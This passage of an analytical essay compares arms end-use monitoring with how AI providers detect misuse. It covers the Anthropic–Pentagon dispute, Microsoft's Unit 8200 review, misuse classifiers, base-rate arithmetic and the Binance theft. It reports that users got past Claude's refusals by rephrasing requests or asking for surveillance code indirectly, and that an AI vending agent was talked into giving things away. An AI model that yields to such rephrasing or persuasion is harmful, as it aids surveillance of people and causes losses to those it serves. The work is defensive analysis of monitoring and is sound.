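The two laws explain why one designation could fall and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech, which a higher court may have to settle. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to other threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

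It is harder to establish how far the phase-out has progressed. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 1 September. Lin blocked the California designation later in March, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But in the California case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

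The dispute was expensive even before the courts ruled. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. A large company with other customers might survive that, but a small supplier that sold mainly to the government would have little freedom to refuse a contract term if refusal brought the same penalty.

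### What other suppliers agreed to

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was fair. In January 2026 he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, and Anthropic's competitors were more accommodating. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly accepted that standard for classified systems in February.

OpenAI announced an agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Its published terms let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business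 to OpenAI, dismissed the filters as "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Google followed in April with a classified agreement that, according to press reports, allows its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

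Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on rules that the government can change. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, OpenAI's restriction would weaken too. But OpenAI kept more practical control, because a filter that it runs could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic's clause could not do. If the Pentagon mainly feared interference by a vendor, it is strange that it found OpenAI's arrangement easier to accept.

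### Who should decide

In March, Lin summarised the disagreement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic said Claude was not ready for the two uses, and the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide what its tools can safely do.

The case for the Pentagon begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a war, and courts can try a soldier who commits a war crime, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier added its own conditions, companies' contracts would set some of the rules for using force, and those rules could differ from one weapon to the next. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues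 that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on.

This argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, and weaker against one that states its limits before the sale. Governments accept such limits whenever they sign an American end-use agreement, and they remain sovereign. Those limits come from another government rather than a company, but who writes them doesn't affect whether an army can fight under them.

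Anthropic's case rests partly on freedom of contract. A company that may refuse to sell at all should usually be able to refuse a particular job, as long as it says so in advance. The case also rests on expertise, because the developer of a model has seen it fail in ways that a customer may not have. Few people would accuse a helicopter manufacturer of usurping the army's authority if it warned the army not to fly above a certain altitude.

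The comparison with the helicopter works for weapons but not for surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question that the Pentagon could test, and Anthropic should be willing to lift the limit if a later model passes. But whether the state should compile files on its citizens from data it may lawfully buy is a political question, and Anthropic can't claim that its engineers know more about it than Congress does. Anthropic can still decline to help, for the same reason that a printer can decline to print a pamphlet.

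An "all lawful uses" term is also weaker than it sounds, because the government usually decides what is lawful, often in secret. Its lawyers may approve a surveillance programme years before a court considers it. A supplier that relies on this term would learn of a breach only from a leak or a court judgment.

The effect of a supplier's refusal depends on how many alternatives the government has. If only one company could provide a capable model, its restrictions would amount to a national policy that nobody had voted for. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. If he did, the refusal kept Anthropic out of two activities but didn't stop the government from carrying them out, and the Pentagon could have simply bought elsewhere.

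### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A strike that day hit a school in the southern city of Minab. About 120 children died, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Newsweek also reports that Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

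Palantir supplied the Maven system, which reportedly ran a model made by Anthropic at the time, and the military chose and attacked the targets. US officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

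Nobody outside the military has established whether Claude played any part in the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Amodei did not know either. His answer is plausible, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. It is also uncomfortable for Anthropic, which justifies its limits by its knowledge of the model but cannot learn from failures it does not see.

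If the officials are right about outdated intelligence, the military had the best chance of preventing the deaths, since it is responsible for keeping its target data current and for approving the strike. Palantir could have helped by showing how old each record was, or by withholding each target until somebody had checked a recent image. Palantir may have done either, because the public evidence does not show what operators saw on their screens. The model maker could have warned both that a language model may summarise an old file as confidently as a new one.

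A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That pace suggests that people may have relied too heavily on the software, but it is weak evidence, because many teams would have worked at the same time and planners may have examined some targets months earlier. To find out, an investigator would need logs showing what Maven recommended for this target, who reviewed the recommendation, and for how long.

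Neither of Anthropic's limits would clearly have prevented the strike. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, so the system would not count as fully autonomous, and the target was not in the United States. There is also no evidence that anyone intended to hit a school, so the strike appears to have been a terrible error rather than misuse. The argument over autonomous weapons was about whether a person must make the decision, but for the families in Minab it mattered more whether that person had accurate information and enough time to question it.

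### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft has shown that a supplier can enforce its terms against a military customer, at least a foreign one. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army's electronic eavesdropping unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

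Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, the company opened a second review with an outside law firm.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September 2025. The reviewers examined the company's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. They did not read the stored material, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had a rule against helping anyone carry out mass surveillance of civilians, and it disabled certain subscriptions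 belonging to a unit of the ministry.

Microsoft cut off only specific storage and AI services, while its cybersecurity work for Israel and other contracts continued. The cut-off also came too late to affect the recordings. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved them out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could not take back the data or stop a competitor from hosting it.

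Still, Microsoft learned a good deal from its billing records without listening to any calls. A provider can know how much storage a military unit rents, where the servers are and which AI tools it pays for, and can ask questions when the quantities look strange. Microsoft had those records in May, but it apparently needed journalists with sources inside the unit to tell it what to look for, and Smith thanked the Guardian for the reporting. Although the case mainly concerned cloud storage, a company that hosts models for an army keeps similar records.

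### American arms in Yemen

Elected governments also supply weapons to other governments, and their record shows how they treat a customer they do not want to lose. Saudi Arabia and its allies began bombing the Houthi movement in Yemen in March 2015, using many American aircraft and bombs. United Nations experts estimated in 2021 that the coalition's air strikes had killed or wounded more than 18,000 civilians.

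The United States was slow to act and did not hold to its decisions. In October 2016 an air strike on a funeral in Sanaa, the capital, killed about 140 people. That December the Obama administration blocked a sale of bomb guidance kits but kept refueling Saudi aircraft. The Trump administration revived the sale the following year. In August 2018 a bomb hit a bus and killed 40 boys on a school trip, and CNN traced the weapon to an American manufacturer.

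In 2019, the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the usual congressional review of about $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Both houses voted to stop the sales, but Trump vetoed their resolutions. The State Department's inspector general later found that officials had followed the legal procedure for declaring an emergency but had not fully assessed the risk to civilians.

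President Biden ended American support for "offensive" operations in Yemen in February 2021 and halted some bomb sales, while promising to keep helping Saudi Arabia defend itself. The distinction let him restrict the Saudis without breaking with them, but it was hard to apply because the same fighter jet can intercept drones and bomb towns. His administration lifted its ban on offensive weapons in August 2024, more than two years into a truce.

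GAO reviewed the monitoring in 2022. The Pentagon had administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates between 2015 and 2021. Officials could not show that they had investigated any possible unauthorised use of American equipment in Yemen, despite years of reports of civilian deaths. The legal penalty for a substantial violation is never applied if nobody investigates.

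Britain, another large supplier, had to examine Saudi strikes more closely because campaigners sued. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by licensing arms without assessing whether earlier strikes had broken the laws of war. The government made the assessment, found some possible violations, called them "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing in July 2020. As in the Dutch case over F-35 parts, the judges could require ministers to make the assessment but left its conclusion to them.

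The United States had more influence over Saudi Arabia than most suppliers have over their customers, because the Saudi air force depended on American parts and maintenance. But it was reluctant to use that influence because it wanted Saudi oil, money and help against Iran. Microsoft restricted its Israeli customer seven weeks after the Guardian's report, but it was giving up only a small part of its business. An AI provider that depends on a few large defence contracts would have the same reason as the United States not to investigate, and if the customer were its own government, it might also expect to be treated as Anthropic was.

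## Checking how the product is used

A supplier that accepts a customer's promise still has to check whether the customer keeps it. Arms exporters and AI providers have different evidence for this. An American official who inspects an army's missile store knows whose missiles they are, but probably won't be nearby when the army fires one. A company that hosts an AI model can read each request as it arrives, but may not know who really sent it or what that person will do with the answer.

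### What Golden Sentry counts

Golden Sentry is the Pentagon's programme for checking on arms it has transferred to other governments. It dates from a 1996 law that requires "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients use American equipment for its intended purposes.

GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reviewed the programme in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras. It covered both the quarterly routine checks and the yearly counts of sensitive items, which the Pentagon calls enhanced monitoring. An official can complete a routine check by observing any item or group of items in the country, however much equipment the recipient has.

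The rule for routine checks is easy to satisfy. Staff completed one check by looking at a social media post that showed COVID-19 vaccines being loaded onto an American-supplied aeroplane, and another by watching five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration. Even so, the teams in Guatemala and Honduras each completed a check every quarter in only one of the five years GAO examined. In El Salvador, staff responsible for enhanced checks monitored 35 sensitive items but missed 268 others because they wrongly thought the rules did not cover them, and nobody was responsible for verifying the list of items to monitor.

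Even perfect records would not have shown how recipients used the equipment. Pentagon officials told GAO that the visits verify only whether the recipient still has the equipment and protects it properly. For example, between 2013 and 2018 the United States gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps for task forces that fight drug trafficking. The Pentagon concluded that in one incident Guatemala had deployed some of them to intimidate American embassy officials, a misuse that a later count of the Jeeps would not have revealed.

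Those Jeeps were outside Golden Sentry because the Pentagon had supplied them under a different law, but Pentagon officials said they would have responded the same way if the programme had covered them. The Pentagon and the State Department reviewed at least five allegations about the Jeeps and at first recorded only one, which made it hard to notice that the same unit kept coming up.

Officials rely mainly on outsiders such as journalists to find misuse. This is sensible up to a point, since the people a weapon is used against are the first to know, but somebody has to follow up on the reports. In 2018, the *Miami Herald* reported that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American-made rifles. The Pentagon had given Honduras rifles of a similar type, but neither department investigated. State Department officials had not considered checking their own department's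 annual human rights reports for leads.

In a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2022), a Pentagon official admitted that staff are "unlikely to observe any misuse of transferred equipment". Embassy officers cannot reasonably be expected to accompany every patrol. But the Pentagon's programme mostly checks how equipment is stored, although Congress had asked for assurance about its use.

### Counting weapons during a war

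Even counting the arms was difficult in Ukraine. The United States evacuated most of its embassy staff in February 2022, shortly before the Russian invasion. When the embassy reopened that August, it had fewer staff, and security rules kept them out of most areas beyond Kyiv. They also had far more arms to monitor. According to GAO's *Ukraine* (2024), the United States had planned more than $42 billion in arms by September 2023 under its two main aid programmes, compared with less than $2 billion in the six fiscal years to 2021.

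In December 2022 the Pentagon relaxed its rules for hostile areas. It stopped requiring a full count of the weapons by serial number on delivery and every year, and it allowed Ukrainian officers to do the reporting. They reported by video call, email and text message, and with barcode scanners that the Pentagon supplied.

In June 2023, checks were overdue for 60 per cent of the sensitive items sent to Ukraine, worth about $1 billion, according to the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2024). By May 2024 that share had fallen to 12 per cent, although the number of items had grown by 81 per cent. DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes the improvement to quarterly reports from the Ukrainian armed forces, identifying serial numbers before shipment, and standard procedures at the supply hubs. American staff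 still did not always know when an ally had passed on American weapons to Ukraine.

The records for Israel got worse over a similar period. The Pentagon had records for 69 per cent of the items under enhanced monitoring before the war in Gaza and for 44 per cent in November 2024, according to *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Ukraine was also at war, so war alone doesn't make good records impossible.

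A dishonest officer can leave things out of a self-report. Ukraine has a strong reason to be open because it wants more weapons, but another recipient might not. GAO recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon formally evaluate the relaxed rules. In March 2026 officials were still promising to do so, according to GAO.

American commanders reported no credible evidence that anyone had diverted or misused the Pentagon's weapons in Ukraine, according to USAID OIG's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), which covers April to June. That is good evidence against large-scale theft, because thousands of missing missiles would be hard to hide for four years. It is weaker evidence against small losses. State Department staff who monitor equipment for Ukrainian law enforcement still could not travel close to the front. Weapons the Russians capture in battle also do not count as diverted.

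### How AI providers look for misuse

A provider that hosts its model has much of the evidence that Golden Sentry lacks, but account names can be misleading. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude describes a criminal who used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account name would have made the attacks appear to come from the key's owner.

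Detection usually starts with a misuse classifier, which is often a smaller AI model. It scores each request or answer, and the provider sets the score at which the system blocks the exchange or alerts a person. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Providers can also use probes, which check the model's internal calculations, rather than the text, for signs of misuse.

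A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can miss a pattern that a person would notice over a week, so investigators look at the whole account and compare it with others. Anthropic used this method to link three propaganda accounts to Iranian state institutions. The users had registered with foreign phone numbers and disguised their location, but they named their employers in conversation and asked for documents with the institutions' names in the footer.

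Tips from outside also help providers find misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own tools. In one case, OpenAI warned Anthropic about people who kept returning to OpenAI's platform after enforcement action against them. Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write tweets about Kenyan politics in batches of 50, meant to look like spontaneous public opinion.

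A model provider sees an attacker's preparations, while a security company sees what happens to the victims, so each can recognise something the other would miss. For example, Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage group using Claude in operations that hijacked hotel wifi to put malware on guests' devices, and Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026.

Microsoft and OpenAI had already combined these views in February 2024, when they reported that OpenAI had closed accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Google took a similar approach in January 2025, when its analysts examined how known government-backed groups were using Gemini. They found that Gemini made the groups more productive but did not give them new kinds of attack. By November 2025, Google had described malware that queried a language model while it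 ran. Starting with known groups greatly reduces the amount of searching, but it cannot find groups that nobody has identified yet.

### The 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. 560 of the users had used Claude to develop malware, and 54 had used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in.

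The authors gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They think the danger really is growing, because more users were asking for help inside live networks, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

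In the study, the number of hacking techniques a person used was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. The median user tried 16. A group that broke into government systems in several countries got the maximum risk score with 30, but several low-risk users tried more than that. The group was unusual because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A monitoring system that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked this group below those low-risk users.

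Anthropic chose these 832 accounts because it had enough detail to analyse them. They are only some of the accounts it banned for cyber misuse, so they don't show how many hackers used Claude. They are also a tiny fraction of all the accounts it banned. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* cites a company figure of 1.45 million for the second half. Those totals cover many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they don't measure hacking either.

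### Surveillance built with Claude

The September report also describes surveillance projects, which show more clearly what a provider can and cannot do about misuse once it finds it.

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the company had used the later stages against real people. Anthropic's description has some outside support. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a leaked brochure to describe an S2T product, and Anthropic says the product's capabilities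 closely matched what it saw.

Anthropic banned a user in Mali too late to stop a surveillance platform built for the state intelligence service. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to design and program the platform, Lakana 360, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had Claude remove its warrant requirement. The ban stopped the subscriber's design work but did not affect the finished platform, which runs on local computers with a local AI model.

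The Mali case is closer to an arms transfer than to an ordinary hosted service, because Anthropic could not take back the code Claude had written, just as the Pentagon could not take back a Jeep it had delivered. When customers misuse a model to build something, the provider has to detect the misuse before they finish.

The third group of cases involved three operations linked to local police and state security bodies in China. In one, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another, Claude helped over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases.

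A state security bureau also asked Claude for the start, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A journalist or a marcher could have asked the same question. The bureau's other requests made the purpose clear. They included daily briefings on dissidents and a manual with instructions for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the Chinese state.

The safeguards had a similar weakness with two Iranian units. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many requests to write surveillance software. One result was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected people's identities from social networks. A marketing firm could have worded a request for such code the same way.

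Anthropic deserves credit for publishing failures that reflect badly on it. But it chose which ones to publish, and outsiders cannot check whether those are typical.

### Why the cases do not give a detection rate

Calculating what share of misuse a provider catches requires knowing how much it misses. Public reports include only some of the cases providers catch, and Anthropic describes its September cases as notable and novel, not typical. A rise in bans could result from more misuse, better detection or stricter rules.

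A provider could roughly estimate how many abusive accounts it has missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose its classifier finds 60 abusive accounts and outside tips identify 20, with 15 on both lists. The classifier found 15 of the 20 accounts in the tips, or 75 per cent. If it finds the same share of all abusive accounts, there are 80 in total. The two lists together contain 65, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

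The estimate assumes that the accounts in the tips are no easier for the classifier to find than the rest. Careless users probably appear in both the tips and the classifier's results, while careful ones appear in neither, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate. Providers can also pay testers to attempt misuse and record how many attempts are caught. This measures the detection rate, but only for the methods the testers think of.

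### A hundred harmful sessions in ten million

Like vetting every customer, filtering sessions produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a provider handles 10 million sessions, each a single conversation or task, and 100 of them are harmful. If its filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it will flag 90 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

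The filter catches 90 harmful sessions and misses 10. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions, or about 10,000, so fewer than one alert in a hundred points to a harmful session. If the provider suspended every flagged customer, it would be acting on about 111 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee.

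Now suppose a second reviewer, a person or a stronger AI model, confirms 90 per cent of the real alerts and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 81 harmful sessions and 200 harmless ones, so more than a quarter of the remaining alerts are real.

Vetting customers can also help. Security testers and virologists set off many false alerts because their honest work resembles misuse. Suppose customers the provider has vetted account for 6,000 of the false alerts and 10 of the real ones. If reviewers set those aside, they have 4,080 alerts to read instead of 10,090.

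| Method | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Filter and second review | 81 | 200 | 29% | 19 |
| Filter, with vetted customers set aside | 80 | 4,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Filter, with vetted customers set aside, and second review | 72 | 80 | 47% | 28 |

Each added step makes the alerts more reliable but lets more harmful sessions go undetected. Ignoring alerts about vetted customers is the riskier step, because it would protect anyone who stole a vetted customer's password. It would be safer for reviewers to read those alerts later.

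The second review also works this well only if the reviewer has evidence the filter didn't have. The 10,000 false alerts are the harmless sessions that the filter rated most like misuse, and another model reading the same text may make the same mistakes. A reviewer who can see the account's history is more likely to distinguish a security tester from an attacker.

An account's history can help even more than the table suggests. Suppose every account in the example runs 20 sessions, so there are 500,000 accounts, and five of them run all 100 harmful sessions. The provider investigates an account only after three alerts. If false alerts occur at random, an innocent account has about a one in 900,000 chance of collecting three, so the provider should expect to investigate fewer than one innocent account. All five abusive accounts would almost certainly reach three alerts, because the filter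 catches nine in ten of their sessions.

In practice, false alerts are not random, since the same security tester may set off the filter every day. Abusers can also spread their work over many accounts. One man in Bangladesh who used Claude to produce fake news rotated through 29. But the calculation shows why providers want to link sessions, and why it matters whether they keep any records.

### When the provider keeps nothing

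Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. A classifier can still score each request as it arrives, but an investigator who gets a tip a week later has no conversations to read. The provider also can't notice a pattern across several weeks, such as the false landlord's repeated searches for the same woman.

In 2026 Anthropic tried to require such records for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), from 9 June it kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offered them. JetStream Security, a security company, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the safeguards had to work over "a retained window of usage data" and not just on single requests. Only approved reviewers could open flagged data, and a permanent log recorded each time they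 did. JetStream Security points out that storing data with these protections is still not equivalent to storing nothing, which matters to hospitals and law firms with duties of confidentiality.

Business customers objected to the data retention requirement, and Anthropic dropped it within three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company promised a new system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which should eventually combine the privacy of zero data retention with sophisticated checks for misuse. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar aim, Private Safety Processing, in August.

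Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use its Fable 5 models with zero data retention for internal business applications. The classifiers still run on all traffic. Limiting the offer to internal use makes sense, because a bank can identify its employees more easily than a public website can identify its visitors. However, Anthropic also allows certain products built on Claude to offer the same option to their business customers, whom Anthropic can observe less directly.

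The 30-day rule would have done little about the surveillance cases because it applied only to Mythos-class models, and the people behind those cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Strict rules for the most capable models are reasonable for preventing a devastating cyberattack, but a government can compile files on its critics with a less capable one.

When a company buys access to a model through a cloud platform, the platform usually has the contract and billing records, while the model's maker may know little about who the customer is. Microsoft's review of its Israeli military customer showed how much a cloud company can learn from such records alone. The platform and the model's maker could agree to warn each other about suspicious customers, but their contract would have to include this. Resellers and proxy networks, which pass on other people's requests, can hide the customer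 from both.

The publisher of an open-weight model depends on journalists, victims and security companies to discover misuse, much as the Pentagon depends on others to discover misuse of its rifles. A provider that hosts its model may be the only company to see any part of a harmful project, as OpenAI was in the Peer Review case.

### How much should providers read?

In the example, using the filter alone would send about 10,000 harmless sessions to a reviewer. Some would contain medical questions, legal advice or unpublished research, and the users would probably never know that a stranger had read them. People who expect their sessions to be read may stop asking questions, including some with good reasons to ask, such as a teenager worried about an overdose.

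But the people abusers target also have privacy to protect. The Malian platform collects call records and text messages from people who never agreed to it. If a provider declined to look at the consultant's requests out of respect for his privacy, it would protect his conversations but leave those of millions of other people exposed.

A reasonable compromise is for software to scan every conversation and for a person to read one only after repeated alerts or a credible complaint. The provider could keep a count of each account's alerts for several months and delete the conversations much sooner. The three-alert rule needs only the count, so it could work even for customers whose prompts the provider never stores, if their contracts allow it. Investigating those customers' alerts would be harder, because the provider could not read what had set off the filter.

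A deployer with strong duties of confidentiality could keep the full records and hand over the relevant part when the provider has grounds to ask. This suits a hospital, which already protects its patients' files and has little reason to hide an employee's misconduct. It would have been useless in Mali, because the intelligence service would have controlled the evidence against itself.

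## Controls the deployer has to run

Arms agreements require the recipient to store the weapons securely, count them and report any that go missing. The supplier can inspect this work but cannot do it from abroad. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model has similar duties, because it knows who its customers are and which employee typed what, and the provider usually doesn't.

### Weapons for Afghan forces

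Between December 2004 and June 2008 the United States shipped about 242,000 small arms, worth about $120 million, to Afghanistan for its army and police. GAO's *Afghanistan Security* (2009) examined whether anyone could account for them. The auditors drew 245 serial numbers at random from the available records, then looked in Afghanistan for each weapon or a document showing where it had gone. From the results they estimated that records were incomplete for about 87,000 weapons, or 36 per cent. The military could not produce serial numbers for about 46,000 of these, and it had serial numbers for the other 41,000 but no record of what had happened to them.

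These were American records of weapons that the US military kept in two Kabul depots until it issued them to Afghan units, so the gaps arose before those units received the weapons. An incomplete record makes theft very hard to notice, though it does not prove that anyone stole the weapon. The first full count at the depots took place in June 2008, and within a month staff discovered that 47 pistols had been stolen.

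Some Afghan units also failed to secure or track their equipment. One police arms room had a wooden door with a miniature padlock. An army unit had not kept a proper equipment register for three years. In Kandahar, a police supply officer who could not read or write held the keys to the store, recorded nothing he gave out, and had handed automatic weapons to civilians. These examples come from advisers who worked with the units but did not report consistently, so they don't show how common such failures were.

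American policy was to issue equipment only after verifying that a unit could account for it. But in February 2008 the command responsible admitted that it was equipping police units before training them to account for the equipment. An AI provider makes the same mistake if it opens a deployer's account before asking about the deployer's controls.

The command also gave the Afghan army 2,410 night-vision devices and did not start counting them for 15 months. The Pentagon agency in charge of monitoring had not enforced its rules because it did not know the command had bought the devices. By luck, only ten were missing. A company can lose track of AI in the same way when one department buys a tool without telling the security staff. Its first inventory should therefore list every AI tool, agent and access key, with a named owner for each.

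### Customers, staff and agents

Besides verifying that its landlords own property, the background-checking firm can require a tenancy application for each search. If it skips these checks, it will see accounts whose searches don't fit their stated business. The checks also protect the firm. Anthropic says one method of opportunistic hackers is to open an account with an inexperienced company and then break out of the part of the system meant for customers.

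Employees and AI agents should be able to do what their work requires and little more. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. Staff talked it into steep discounts, and in a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were small, but an agent with access to people's addresses might be just as easy to persuade.

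Instructions to the agent are a weak defence against persuasion, since both work through the text the agent reads. A stronger defence is a limit in ordinary software that the agent cannot change, such as a minimum price for the vending machine. Anthropic's usage policy already requires independent limits of this kind for dangerous machinery. For a search tool, the deployer could choose not to connect the agent to location data. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what providers and deployers know. The provider may see an agent's requests without knowing which databases the agent can open, which is another reason for the deployer to set these limits.

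### Access keys and the Binance theft

An access key lets a program use a model on a customer's account, and anyone who has the key can usually do the same. According to Anthropic, criminals stole one company's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one of the keys for about three weeks, including to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform.

The owner may therefore have guarded its own computers well and still lost the key. It could have limited the damage by giving each vendor a separate key, restricted to that vendor's task and subject to a spending cap, and by setting an alert for unusual use. Three weeks of hacking ought to stand out on the account of a company that uses AI to summarise contracts. Developers can also leak keys by accident. One member of the same criminal group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords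 and keys left in the code.

A deployer also has to be able to cancel a key quickly, without needing a meeting first. In one of the break-ins, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token, which works much like a key, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, had trouble with both permissions and speed in October 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's account. In September, an engineer looking for a new job downloaded malicious code as an "assignment" from a fake employer. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. One colleague had a token for deploying software, which the attackers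 used on 29 October to run the program that started emptying the wallets.

The hackers took about $6.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Only one step of this attack involved AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out that every other step used familiar methods, including an overly broad permission to deploy software. The theft might well have succeeded without the AI tool. Muncaster does not explain how the tool helped the attackers reach the other computers or which model it used, so we cannot judge whether the model's provider could have noticed anything.

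Binance, however, controlled the tool and decided what it could reach. It could have given the tool its own narrow permissions and required a second person's approval before the tool accessed another employee's computer. The theft came nine days after the tool was misused, so an alert on the first day could have given Binance time to prevent it.

Binance had responded well to a warning in June, when it noticed that one of the wallet engineers had downloaded a tampered program. It replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. It was less prepared to shut the attackers out during the theft. AsiaOne reports that Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking their authorisations, which slowed its response, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Rehearsing that step beforehand would have cost very little compared with the theft. Binance has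 since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls.

### Logs that lead to a person

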